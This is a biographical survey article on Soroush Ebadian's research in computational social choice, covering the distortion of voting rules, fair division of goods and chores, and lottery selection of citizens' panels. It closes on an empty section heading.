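# Soroush Ebadian: research on voting, fair division and aligning AI with many people

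## Career, co-authors and field

Soroush Ebadian is a computer scientist who works on computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions. Ebadian earned a doctorate in the theory group at the University of Toronto and published fifteen conference papers between 2022 and 2025, most of them with the Toronto professor Nisarg Shah. The papers cover voting, dividing goods and chores, and selecting citizens' assemblies by lottery, and one is about an AI system that has to serve people with conflicting goals. The University of Toronto's *Student Alumni* page now lists Ebadian as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models.

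Social choice theory studies how a group should reach a decision when its members want different things. It developed mostly in economics. *Societal Impact of Computational Social Choice*, by Lackner, Mattei and colleagues, places the computational branch between that tradition and theoretical computer science. Computer scientists also ask how much information a rule needs about the voters, how long it takes to compute the winner, and how far the winner can be from the best possible outcome.

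### Five residents and one budget

Suppose five residents have money for one project: a library, a garden or a car park. Three rank the library first, the garden second and the car park last. The other two rank the garden first, the car park second and the library last.

Plurality voting counts only first places, so the library wins by three to two. The Borda count uses the whole ranking. Each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so here a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place nothing. The garden gets 7 points, the library 6 and the car park 2, so the garden wins on the same ballots.

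An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The car park fails this test because all five residents prefer the garden. Pareto optimality is a sensible minimum requirement, but it doesn't help in choosing between the library and the garden, since both meet it.

The Borda count can also reverse the order of two options when nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better. Suppose the two garden supporters move the car park from second place to last, which lifts the library to second. They still prefer the garden to the library, but the library now leads by 8 points to 7. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of problem is unavoidable. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two options by looking only at how people order those two. With three or more options,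 the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always become the group's. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues date modern social choice theory from this theorem in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024).

One response is to argue about which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Much of Ebadian's work on voting belongs to a different line of research, which puts a number on how badly a rule can go wrong. For that, one first has to say what going wrong means, and rankings are too thin for the job. They record that a resident prefers the library to the garden but not by how much. A utility fills the gap: it is a number for how much an option is worth to a person. Add up everyone's utilities for an option $x$ and the result is its social welfare,

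$$\text{sw}(x)=\sum_i u_i(x),$$

where $u_i(x)$ is the utility of $x$ to person $i$.

Utilities are hard to collect. A resident can rank three projects just by comparing them with each other, but to report utilities, they have to decide that the garden is worth, say, 0.37 of a library, on a scale that matches their neighbours' scales. Hardly anyone has such a number in mind, so elections usually collect rankings, and the voting rule has to pick a winner without information about how strongly anybody feels.

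An example shows how much this can matter. Each resident has six points of utility, spread over the three projects. Here are two ways to assign the points that fit the ballots above. Equal numbers stand for near-ties, which the resident broke in the order on the ballot.

| Points for library, garden, car park | Library's welfare | Garden's welfare | Car park's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm majority: three residents at 2, 2, 2; two at 0, 6, 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
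| Fervent majority: three residents at 6, 0, 0; two at 2, 2, 2 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

The garden produces three times as much welfare as the library in the first row, while the library produces five and a half times as much as the garden in the second. Because the ballots are identical in both rows, no voting rule can distinguish between them.

These rows are also the worst cases for the two options. The three library supporters rank it first of three, so each gives it at least 2 of their 6 points, and their total for the library, $L$, is at least 6. They give the garden no more than $L$, and the other two residents can add at most 12, so the garden's welfare is at most $L+12$. The ratio of garden to library is therefore at most $1+12/L$, which is at most 3. The car park needs no separate check because it never beats the garden. If the garden is chosen, the ratio can be higher. Its two supporters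 guarantee it only 4 points, while the library can get 18 from its own supporters and 4 from the other two residents, so the ratio of library to garden can reach 22/4, or 5.5.

On these ballots, picking the library guarantees at least a third of the best possible welfare, whatever the residents privately feel. Picking the garden guarantees only two elevenths, and picking the car park guarantees nothing, since its welfare might be zero. Researchers use the term "distortion" for the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the chosen option. A voting rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible sets of ballots.

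Plurality voting beats the Borda count here, which may seem odd for such a crude rule. If lukewarm majorities are much more common than fervent ones, the garden is probably the better choice, but a worst-case analysis does not account for how common each case is. Its guarantee holds whichever feelings are more common. It still assumes that everybody's points add up to the same total. Without that assumption, a single resident whose numbers ran into the millions could outweigh the other four. A high total can also leave some people with very little, which is a problem of fairness rather than welfare, and about half of Ebadian's papers address it.

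### From graph algorithms to Toronto

Ebadian started out in a different field. The computer-science bibliography dblp, on its page *Soroush Ebadian*, lists two papers from 2019, both about algorithms for networks and points.

The longer of the two, *Fast Algorithm for K-Truss Discovery on Public-Private Graphs* (Ebadian and Huang, 2019), is about finding tightly knit groups in a social network. Its title page lists Ebadian at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and at Hong Kong Baptist University, where Xin Huang worked. A k-truss is the largest part of a network in which any two linked people have at least k − 2 mutual friends inside that same part. People hide some of their links, so each user sees the public network plus their own private links and has a slightly different network to search. Finding k-trusses from scratch for every user is slow.

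Ebadian and Huang instead index the public network once and then update the index for whichever user is asking. An older method added that user's private links one at a time, while theirs removes the user and reinserts them with all their links at once. On eight real networks, inserting a person this way was between 11 and 50 times faster than adding the links one by one. But the test favored the new method because it treated every link of the inserted people as private. The older method can be faster when a user has many public links and few private ones, so Ebadian and Huang trained a classifier to predict which method would be faster for a given user. On four scientific co-authorship datasets, it was right 84 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 72 percent for a baseline that used only the user's number of links.

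In the other 2019 paper, Ebadian and Hamid Zarrabi-Zadeh give a simple randomised algorithm for the "all nearest neighbors" problem, which is to find the closest other point to each point in a set. Zarrabi-Zadeh works on computational geometry and now heads Sharif's computer engineering department. Ebadian presented the paper at the Canadian Conference on Computational Geometry (CCCG 2019).

The next entry in dblp is a 2021 preprint on dividing chores, written with Shah and Dominik Peters, and every later entry is about collective decisions. Toronto's alumni page lists Ebadian's doctorate and current job at Anthropic, but it gives no thesis title, adviser or dates and doesn't describe the job. The thesis is also missing from a list of doctoral theses kept by the COMSOC Community, a network of researchers in the field, though the list's maintainers warn that it is incomplete. Shah is the most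 likely adviser, but that is an inference from how much the two published together.

### Fifteen papers and their authors

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so the conference papers are the body of work. Those from 2022 to 2025 divide as follows.

| Subject | Papers | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 6 | AAMAS (2), EC, NeurIPS, IJCAI, AAAI |
| Fair division and fairness criteria | 6 | AAAI (3), AAMAS, IJCAI, EAAMO |
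| Choosing citizens' panels by lot | 2 | NeurIPS, AAMAS |
| AI alignment | 1 | NeurIPS |

NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI, which are large general conferences on artificial intelligence and machine learning, account for nine of the fifteen. AAMAS is the main conference on systems of several interacting agents. EC covers economics and computation, and EAAMO covers equity and access in algorithms. AI conferences have long published voting theory. One of the voting papers, published at AAAI in 2025, won an outstanding paper award there.

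Shah co-wrote twelve of the fifteen papers. Shah's CV lists a 2016 doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University with a thesis called *Optimal Social Decision Making*, a year at Harvard, a move to Toronto in 2017, and the 2024 Computers and Thought Award, which IJCAI gives to an outstanding young AI scientist. The CV also shows that Ebadian joined a research programme already under way. By 2021 Shah had written several papers on distortion, including a survey of the subject's first fifteen years. Aris Filos-Ratsikas, who also worked on the survey, later co-wrote two of Ebadian's papers.

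Most of the other frequent co-authors are connected to Shah through academic supervision. Ariel Procaccia, now at Harvard, supervised Shah's thesis and co-wrote two of the fifteen papers. Evi Micha, who co-wrote three, did a doctorate at Toronto under Shah and then, according to Micha's home page, a postdoctoral fellowship with Procaccia before moving to the University of Southern California. Mohamad Latifian, who co-wrote four, also did a doctorate at Toronto, followed by a postdoctoral post at Edinburgh. Anson Kahng, who co-wrote one voting paper, was another of Procaccia's doctoral students. Ben Cookson wrote two of the fair-division papers with Ebadian and Shah while a master's student at Toronto, supervised by Shah and Allan Borodin according to Cookson's *About Me* page.

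A few co-authors came from outside this circle. Peters trained at Oxford, Filos-Ratsikas at Aarhus, and Rupert Freeman, who co-wrote two of the papers on fairness, at Duke under Conitzer. Overall, though, the work comes from a small group who share tools and tastes, especially a preference for provable guarantees. The group also has practical interests. Procaccia credits Shah and Ebadian with reviving Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, after it stopped working in 2022.

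*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024), the one alignment paper, applies voting theory to an AI system whose users want different things from it. The team was slightly different, as Shah was not an author and Parand Alamdari was at Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in the same city. Others in the field were turning to alignment at about the same time. Conitzer and colleagues published their case for using social choice in AI alignment in April 2024, and Shah gave a talk called "Social Choice for AI Alignment" that June. Micha now describes citizens' assemblies and the training of AI on human feedback as two applications of the same question. So the paper looks like a continuation of the doctoral work, and like one of several attempts by people who knew each other to apply the same methods to AI.

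Ebadian's name comes first on eleven of the fifteen papers and second on the other four, mostly because theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically. Shah's CV notes that all of Shah's conference papers use this order, and the three papers without Shah do too. Being listed first therefore doesn't indicate the main contributor, as it would in many fields. The author lists also don't show who had which idea, so the results and opinions in these papers belong to all of their authors.

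## Voting when only rankings are known

A lottery can beat a fixed choice even with only two options. Suppose half of the voters rank a above b, and the other half rank b above a. Each voter in the first half values a at 1 and b at 0, while each voter in the second half values both options at about 0.5. Averaged over all voters, a is worth 0.75 and b is worth 0.25, so picking b loses a factor of 3. The ballots would look the same if the b supporters were the ones with the strong preference, and then picking a would lose a factor of 3. Any deterministic rule, meaning one that names a single winner, therefore has a distortion of at least 3. A fair coin yields 0.5 in both cases and loses only a factor of 1.5. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues found in *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) that, with two options, 3 is the best possible distortion for a deterministic rule and 1.5 is the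 best possible for a lottery.

The difference grows quickly with the number of options, m. Under plurality voting, at least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them gives it at least 1/m of their utility. With n voters, the winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No option's welfare can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor, so the best distortion for such rules is of order m².

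Lotteries can do much better, but Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that they cannot beat order √m. An example with √m equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite, shows why. Any lottery gives at least one of those favourites a probability of 1/√m or less. The group that prefers this option may care only about it, while everybody else likes all m options equally. In that case, the favourite's welfare is at least n/√m, and the lottery's is at most 2n/m, which is smaller by a factor of √m/2.

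### The stable lottery rule

Boutilier's team also constructed a lottery with distortion of order √m · log\* m. The factor log\* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m to reach 1 or less, and it is at most 5 for any ballot that could exist. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) removed this factor in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. This settled an open problem, though by itself the improvement would hardly matter to anyone running an election.

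More usefully, the new rule also works for more kinds of utilities. Boutilier's lottery relied on each person's utilities adding up to 1. The new guarantee needs only that no option is worth more than 1 to anyone and that each person's utilities total at least 1. This covers, for example, voters who find each option either acceptable (1) or not (0).

The rule relies on committees, even though the election has a single winner. Take a lottery over committees of √m options. It is stable if, for every option a, the expected number of voters who prefer a to the whole committee is below n/√m. Such a lottery always exists, whereas a single committee with the same property may not. The rule then flips a fair coin:

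- On heads, it draws a committee from the stable lottery and picks one of its members at random.
- On tails, it picks one of all m options at random.

The √m bound follows from the definitions. Let a be the best option. On average, fewer than n/√m voters prefer a to every member of the committee drawn. Each gets at most 1 from a, so together they contribute less than n/√m to its welfare. Tails alone adds at least n/(2m) to the rule's welfare, which is more than 1/(2√m) of that amount. Every other voter likes some committee member at least as much as a, so a random member gives them, on average, at least 1/√m of what a would. Heads comes up half the time, so it adds at least 1/(2√m) of what these voters would get from a. The distortion is therefore at most 2√m, or 20 for 100 options, while deterministic rules can have a distortion on the order of 10,000.

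Ebadian and colleagues explain intuitively why fair committees help welfare. If a rule neglects a large group's favourites, welfare is low whenever that group has strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent.

A weakness of the rule is that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their rankings. This follows from an earlier result that any rule that prevents this has distortion of at least order √(m log m) when utilities add up to 1.

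### Proportional fairness

The same paper also takes up fairness between voters. It measures the proportional fairness of a lottery x by comparing it with every alternative lottery y:

$$\text{PF}(x)=\max_y \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{u_i(y)}{u_i(x)}.$$

This score is the largest average factor by which switching to another lottery could change people's utilities. The lowest and best possible score is 1. If one switch could triple the utility of half the voters, the score would be at least 1.5, so a low score means that no large group could gain a lot from the same switch. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a thousand doesn't change the score, because only the ratio between that person's utilities matters.

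When utilities are known, a score of 1 is always achievable. Ebadian and colleagues prove that when only rankings are known, some lottery always scores of order log m or better, whatever the hidden utilities, and that for some sets of rankings no lottery can guarantee a better order. The rule that selects this lottery differs from the stable lottery rule, and a computer can find a nearly optimal lottery in reasonable time.

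The guarantee also holds for Nash welfare, the geometric mean of everyone's utilities. The team's 2022 conference poster listed as an open problem whether constant distortion is possible for Nash welfare. The journal version shows that it is not, and that order log m is the best possible. A similar guarantee applies to budgets if the lottery's probabilities are treated as shares of money. Roughly, no group with 30 percent of the voters could take 30 percent of the budget and make all its members better off by much more than a factor of order log m.

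### Asking for a few utilities

An organiser who doesn't know people's utilities can ask for some of them. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025), which won the AAAI award, works out how much this helps. Its main setting is matching n people to n items, such as doctors to offices. Each person ranks all the items and then answers λ questions of the form "how much is this item worth to you?"

Without any questions, the distortion is unbounded, because the paper does not assume that utilities add up to the same total. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues had shown that one question reduces it to order n and two reduce it to order √n, but the best achievable distortion with three was unknown. Ebadian and Shah's method achieves a distortion of at most λ · n^(1/λ) with λ questions, without using a lottery.

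With 10,000 people and two questions, it works like this:

1. Ask each person how much their favourite item is worth.
2. Line people up from the highest answer to the lowest, and pretend that there are 100 copies of each item. Each person in turn takes their favourite among the copies left.
3. Ask each person how much the item they took is worth.
4. Choose the real matching with the highest welfare that the answers guarantee. An item counts for at least as much as anything the person ranked below it and put a number on.

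The proof compares the result with the ideal matching. Some people prefer their item in the ideal matching to the one they took in step 2. They missed it because 100 people with answers at least as high had already taken every copy, so this group accounts for at most a hundredth of the total of the first answers. The final matching is worth at least a ten-thousandth of that total, so the loss on this group is at most a factor of 100. Everybody else took something at least as good as their ideal item. Those choices can be spread over 100 matchings, the best of which has at least a hundredth of their total value. This adds another factor of 100, for 200 altogether.

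For 10,000 people, the formula gives 10,000 with one question, 200 with two, about 65 with three and 40 with four. Its minimum is about 25, with nine questions. Amanatidis and colleagues had also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/λ) for any fixed number of questions λ. With two questions, another method might therefore improve on 200 by a constant factor, but its worst-case loss would still grow roughly tenfold when the number of people grows a hundredfold.

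Ebadian and Shah prove a similar result for elections, using approximately stable committees instead of the copies. For a fixed number of questions, the distortion is of order min(n, m)^(1/λ), which is also optimal when there are at least about as many voters as options.

Answers to these questions need to be comparable between people, which is plausible for amounts of money but less so for ratings of happiness. Someone who exaggerates also gains priority over others. People have to wait for each other's answers between rounds, which Ebadian and Shah acknowledge as a limitation.

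### Simpler rules and small elections

A stable lottery is hard to explain to voters. *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* (2023), by Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, studies rules that add one simple random step to a familiar method. One kind awards points as usual, then gives each option a chance of winning proportional to its points. The other picks at random from a shortlist, such as the three options with the most Borda points.

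In the worst case, randomised Borda has distortion of order m^(5/4), and randomised plurality, which picks a randomly chosen voter's first choice, has distortion of order m^(3/2). Both are worse than ignoring the ballots and picking an option at random, which has distortion of order m. For shortlist rules, the best possible order is between m^(2/3) and m^(4/5).

Such orders hide constant factors, which matter in small elections. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* gives actual values for up to five options:

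| Options | Best deterministic scoring rule found | Randomised plurality | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower bound for any lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.16 | 1.87 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 8.33 | 3.00 | 2.19 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 11.42 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 2.30 |

With five options, a simple scoring lottery is close to the best that any rule could do. This can be calculated because Ebadian and colleagues proved that the worst case always has a simple form, in which each voter likes their top few options equally and gets nothing from the rest. The same fact led to a method for finding the best lottery for a given set of ballots that was usually 10 to 30 times faster than the earlier one in tests with 30 to 50 options.

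Ebadian, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *The Distortion of Approval Voting with Runoff*, found that adding a runoff to approval voting makes its distortion worse. In this system, voters mark every option they approve of, two finalists advance, and a majority vote decides between them. The researchers blame the majority vote, and suggest that each finalist should instead win with a probability equal to the share of voters who prefer it.

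### Metric distortion

Another branch of the field replaces utilities with distances. Voters and options are points in a space, perhaps of political opinions, and an option is better for a voter the closer it is to them. The aim is to choose an option with a low total distance from the voters. Because all distances are measured in the same space, they are already on a common scale.

Distortion is far lower here. The best deterministic rule has distortion 3, however many options there are. The best possible value for lotteries is still unknown, but it is at least about 2.1126. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) comes close to that bound, improving on earlier records of 2.753 and then 2.5. Shah's rule uses a lottery related to the stable lottery, in which hardly any voters prefer a given rival to the best of several draws, with the number of draws chosen at random.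 No rule of this type can get below 2.136, so closing the remaining gap will take a different approach. Shah obtained the proofs by closely guiding the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol, and verified the results.

These numbers apply when every voter ranks all the options, which is impractical when there are thousands. In 2024, Ebadian, Halpern and Micha asked what is possible when each voter compares only t pairs of options (*Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons*). Their examples are Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's comments, and the training of language models on human judgements of which output is better.

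Their method handles the options in batches of t + 1, with a new group of voters for each batch. The first half of the group each give a point to their favourite. The others then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points. The last option left joins the next batch. The distortion is at most 6⌈(m − 1)/t⌉ + 1, and no method can get below m/t − 1. With 1,000 options (m) and ten comparisons per voter (t), the best achievable distortion is therefore between 99 and 601. If the organiser has to fix all the questions in advance, it is at least 99,999. These guarantees are weak, and Ebadian and colleagues say their bounds become impractical when the number of options is enormous.

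### Typical elections and the choice of scale

The main objection to this work is that worst cases may not reflect how voting rules perform in ordinary elections. The objection applies especially to lotteries. If one knows how likely each set of utilities is, a lottery's expected welfare is a weighted average of the options' expected welfare, so picking the option with the highest expected welfare is at least as good. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) includes a proof of this. In the opening example, if each half of the voters is equally likely to be the one that cares, flipping a coin protects against the bad case but does not raise expected welfare.

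*Optimal Voting* (2026) gives conditions under which deterministic scoring rules produce the highest expected welfare of any voting rule. Randomised scoring rules still have the advantage that nobody can gain by misreporting a ranking.

In the 2023 paper on explainable rules, Ebadian and colleagues simulated elections with 100 voters and 5 to 50 options, in which the rankings varied from nearly identical to completely random. Randomised plurality, despite its poor worst-case bound, beat all four deterministic rules in almost every setting. However, they scored each rule by the worst utilities that fit the simulated ballots, so the advantage of lotteries may still depend on contrived utilities, even though it doesn't depend on contrived ballots. Some evidence also suggests that the choice of rule matters less in practice than the bounds imply. In the real competitions examined in *Metric-Distortion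 Bounds under Limited Information* (2021), the actual winner was typically the candidate with the lowest metric distortion.

The objection also concerns scale, because bounds can change when utilities have a maximum of 1 instead of a sum of 1. For rules that are immune to misreporting, the best possible order rises from √(m log m) to m^(2/3). The stable lottery rule's √m guarantee holds on both scales, and proportional fairness does not depend on the scale. Using distances also avoids the problem, but this assumes that preferences fit into a space. Shah notes that rules designed for distances can do poorly on utilities, and vice versa.

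Ebadian and colleagues also leave open whether voting rules with low distortion give organisers what they want in practice. They cite a project that used the Borda count to distribute donated food, where drivers' travel distances and the poverty of recipients' neighbourhoods also mattered.

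## Dividing goods and chores, and choosing citizens' panels

An election has one result for everybody, but when people divide an inheritance or a list of household chores, each gets a separate share and can compare it with the others. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. This is often impossible when the items cannot be split.

Suppose Ana and Ben inherit a piano, a camera and a lamp, which they each value at 6, 3 and 2. The total is 11, so one of them will end up with less. Researchers therefore often settle for envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which means that any envy would disappear if a single item were removed from the envied person's share. If Ana gets the piano and Ben gets the rest, Ben envies Ana because her share is worth 6 and his is worth 5. Without the piano she would have nothing, so the division is EF1. If Ana gets the piano and the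 camera, the division is not EF1, because Ben has only the lamp and would still envy Ana's camera if the piano were removed.

For chores, the numbers show how much a person dislikes each one, and the item to remove comes from the envious person's own share. If Ana cleans the oven (6) while Ben mops the floor (3) and takes out the rubbish (2), Ana envies Ben, but she would not if the oven were removed from her share.

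### Easy and difficult chores

EF1 and Pareto optimality are each easy to achieve alone. Taking turns to pick gives EF1, but it can leave people with chores they would gladly swap. Giving each chore to whoever minds it least is Pareto optimal, but the same person might get every chore.

For goods, maximising the product of everyone's utilities, known as Nash welfare, gives a division that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. Chores have no such rule. Giving someone no chores minimises the product of people's disutilities, by making it zero, while maximising the product tends to give people the chores they hate. In 2021, nobody knew whether a division of chores with both properties always exists.

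Ebadian, Peters and Shah (2021), in *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores*, proved that it does when costs have only two levels. Each person sorts the chores into easy ones, which cost 1, and difficult ones, which cost p. The number p is the same for everyone, but people can disagree about which chores are difficult. This is also practical, since sorting chores into two piles is much easier than putting a number on each.

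Their algorithm gives every chore an imaginary wage and lets people hold only the chores that burden them least per dollar. The resulting division minimises a weighted sum of everyone's burdens. It is therefore Pareto optimal, because any change that helped one person and hurt nobody would lower that sum. Fairness also becomes a matter of balancing wages, because other people's chores would burden me at least as much per dollar as my own do. So if my wages without my best-paid chore are no higher than yours, any envy I have of you would disappear if that chore were removed from my share.

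Suppose Ana finds all five chores easy, while Ben finds only the dishes easy. An easy chore takes 1 unit of effort and a difficult one takes 2. At the start, Ben does the dishes, Ana does the other four chores, and each chore pays $2, so Ana earns $8 and Ben earns $2. The algorithm can't move any of Ana's chores to Ben yet, because they would take him twice as much effort per dollar as the dishes. It therefore cuts the wage for the dishes to $1. Every chore now takes Ben the same effort per dollar, so the algorithm moves two of Ana's chores to him, and Ana earns $4 and Ben $5. Ben would still prefer Ana's two remaining chores, which would take him 4 units of effort instead of 5, but not if he could drop one of his difficult chores.

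With more people, chores move along chains, and one wage cut might undo the effect of another. Most of the proof is needed to rule this out. Ebadian and colleagues show that the algorithm cuts wages at most once for each person, so it finishes in reasonable time. Garg and colleagues independently proved the same result, also using wages.

The general question stayed open until *Existence of Fair and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Chores* (Mahara, 2025) proved that such a division exists whenever the burden of a set of chores is the sum of the burdens of the individual chores. The proof combines a fixed-point theorem with an algorithm, and yields a fast method only when the number of people is fixed. The two-level algorithm doesn't have this restriction, so it remains useful for large groups.

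These results can't be extended much further. *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity* (2026) gives a two-person example in which no division is both EF1 and Pareto optimal, because some chores are less of a burden when one person does them together. A stronger condition than EF1 requires envy to disappear whichever chore is removed, even the smallest. In *EFX for Additive Chores*, He and Tao (2026) showed that this condition can conflict with Pareto optimality for any group of four or more, even when chores have only two levels of burden. With three levels, it can be impossible to satisfy even without Pareto optimality.

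Some of this research has reached the public through Spliddit, the fair-division website. More than 10,000 people have used its method for dividing goods, which maximises the product of utilities, to settle matters such as estates and divorces. According to Procaccia, the version that Shah and Ebadian revived has "a vastly improved algorithm for dividing chores". Procaccia doesn't name the algorithm, so it is unclear whether it is the one with two cost levels.

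### Repeated, restricted and priced divisions

Three AAAI 2025 papers, first released as preprints in 2024, add complications that are common in practice. In *Temporal Fair Division*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) study goods that arrive day by day, such as food bank deliveries. They ask how fair a division can be both on each day and over the whole period if the organiser knows what is coming. They prove that each day's division can satisfy a strong form of EF1, which holds for any values that fit people's rankings, while everyone ends the period at most one item short of an equal share by their own valuation. With two people, the running total can also be EF1 after every day, but this is not always possible with more people.

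Sometimes the rules also forbid certain divisions. Students can take only so many courses, for example, and reviewers only so many papers. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024), in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, study matroid constraints, a broad family of restrictions that includes limits on how many items of each type a person may receive. They show that maximising the product of utilities under these constraints gives a Pareto optimal division in which everyone values their own share at least half as much as anyone else's with one item removed.

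Courts and families often divide property by its market value, which may have little to do with how much each person values it. In *Fair Division with Market Values*, Barman, Ebadian and colleagues (2024) ask whether a division can be fair by both measures. They prove that there is always a division that is EF1 by personal values and satisfies the stronger, ranking-based form of EF1 by market values. They also give an example with two people and seven goods in which no division satisfies the stronger form by both measures.

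Two other papers connect fair division with the work on voting. A public decision has no individual shares for people to envy, so Ebadian, Freeman and Shah propose a different test of fairness in *Harm Ratio* (2024). They consider an outcome fair if nobody could more than double their utility at the expense of just one other person. In *Efficient Resource Allocation with Secretive Agents* (2022), the same three researchers calculate exactly how much welfare a division can lose when some people reveal nothing about their preferences.

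### When a random panel is representative

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, picked by lottery, who discuss a public question and recommend what to do about it. More than 40 organisations in over 25 countries use them, and two regional parliaments in Belgium work alongside permanent assemblies. The textbook method is uniform selection, in which every possible panel is equally likely. With k seats and n people, each person has a k/n chance of getting a seat. On average, panels have the same make-up as the population, but an individual panel can be far from it.

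In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?* (2022), Ebadian, Kehne and colleagues proposed a precise way to measure this. They assume a distance between any two people, called a representation metric, which might depend on traits such as age, education and income. The closer two people are, the better one represents the other. They measure how badly a panel represents a person by the distance from that person to the q-th closest panel member. With q = 1, people want one member like themselves, and with q above half the panel's size, they want a majority.

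Ebadian and Micha use an example to show why the average distance would be a worse measure. A 40-year-old might face a panel with two 40-year-olds, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old, or one with two 30-year-olds and two 50-year-olds. The average age difference is ten years for both panels. But with q = 2, the measure is the distance to the second-closest member, which is zero for the first panel and ten years for the second, where nobody is 40.

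The 2022 paper scores a lottery by dividing the total cost of the best possible panel by the lottery's expected total cost, then takes the worst case over all metrics. A perfect score is 1. This score is the reciprocal of distortion, applied to panels instead of election winners.

If people want a majority of the panel to be like them, uniform selection scores at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k-q+1}{k}.$$

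For a panel of 100 and q = 51, this is a quarter, so the expected cost is at most four times the minimum. The guarantee gets weaker as q approaches k. It holds because any two majorities of the same panel overlap, so if two people both had low costs, some panel member would be close to both. That can't happen when the two people are far apart. If the population is spread out, even the best panel has a high cost, and a random one is not much worse. The organisers don't need to know the metric, and any other lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of selection has the same guarantee.

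When q is at most half the panel, the guarantee disappears. Suppose a city has a million people, a remote village has 50, and people differ only in where they live. The panel has 100 seats, and everyone wants 50 members from their own community. Only panels with all 50 villagers and 50 city residents have zero cost. But a lottery that always picks such a panel gives city residents only about half the chance they would have if everyone were equally likely to be chosen. Any lottery that gives them more must sometimes pick a panel with a different split, so its expected cost is above zero and its score is zero. Ebadian and colleagues prove that this can happen to any lottery that gives everyone a chance somewhat higher than q/n.

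Their compromise is an algorithm called RandomReplace, which starts with a panel that has a low total cost and draws q people at random from the population. Each newcomer takes the seat of one of the q panel members closest to them. Everyone then has at least a q/n chance of a seat, and if the original panel was the best possible, the score is at least 1/(q + 1). With 100 seats and q = 50, the guaranteed score is 1/51, and no lottery with the same minimum chance can guarantee more than 1/25.

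These are worst cases, and uniform selection did much better on real data. The researchers built metrics from US census records and the British part of the European Social Survey, giving each characteristic a random weight. Uniform selection scored above 50 percent, including for q below k/2, except on the census data when q was close to the panel size. The researchers conclude that uniform selection may be a good choice in practice.

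### Seats in proportion to size

The village example also suggests that total cost is the wrong target. A panel that reserves half its seats for 50 people out of a million is perfect by this measure, but hardly anyone would call it representative. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) replaces it with a condition called the core. A group with 10 percent of the population is entitled to 10 percent of the seats. A panel is in the core if no group could fill its share of seats in a way that lowers the cost for every member of the group. The groups don't have to be defined in advance, so the condition also covers combinations such as high-income Black women, whom separate quotas for race, gender and income can miss.

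Some populations have no panel in the core, so Ebadian and Micha aim for an approximation. Their algorithm, FairGreedyCapture, also gives everyone exactly the same chance of a seat. For 1,000 people and 20 seats, it works like this:

1. Give each person a 2 percent chance of selection.
2. Draw a circle around every person and expand all the circles at the same speed. Once the people inside one have unused chances that add up to 100 percent, which takes 50 people at first, turn those chances into a group with one seat.
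3. Continue until there are 20 groups. Some people may have part of their 2 percent in one group and part in another.
4. Pick one person from each group, using a lottery that never picks anyone twice and keeps everybody's overall chance at 2 percent. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that such a lottery exists.

Every panel this method can produce satisfies the core up to a factor of 6, meaning that no group could use its seats to reduce every member's cost to less than a sixth. The guarantee holds for every q at once, so the organisers don't have to decide how many similar panel members each person needs. No lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee a factor below 2.

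The argument is simplest for q = 1. Suppose 50 people all want Rosa to represent them, and the one farthest from her is at distance R. A circle of radius R around Rosa contains all 50. By the time the circles reach that size, at least one of the 50 must have part of their chance in some group. That group's circle has a radius of at most R, so its panel member is within 2R of this person and within 4R of the person farthest from Rosa. Switching to Rosa therefore can't reduce the farthest person's distance to their nearest representative by more than a factor of 4. A more careful proof lowers this factor to about 3.57.

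Uniform selection satisfies a similar condition on average, with a factor of 4, but individual panels can violate the core by an unbounded factor. This happened in tests with 40 seats on the census data, where about 8.3 percent of the population had exactly the same characteristics and were therefore entitled to three seats. For q = 3, uniform selection gave them too few in 36 percent of the tests. FairGreedyCapture always gave them enough, and its average violation stayed below 1.6 for every q. In the British survey, which has about 250 characteristics, no profile covered more than 0.2 percent of the population, and uniform selection had no such failures. For large q, the two methods performed about equally well on both datasets. The more complicated lottery therefore seems useful mainly when a population has large groups of very similar people and people need only a few panel members like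 themselves.

A representative panel might still make unrepresentative decisions. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) studied this problem using metric distortion, and its results favour FairGreedyCapture. On average, decisions by FairGreedyCapture's panels have the same near-optimal guarantee as those by uniformly selected panels, and the method also limits how bad any single panel's decision can be.

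### Volunteers and quotas

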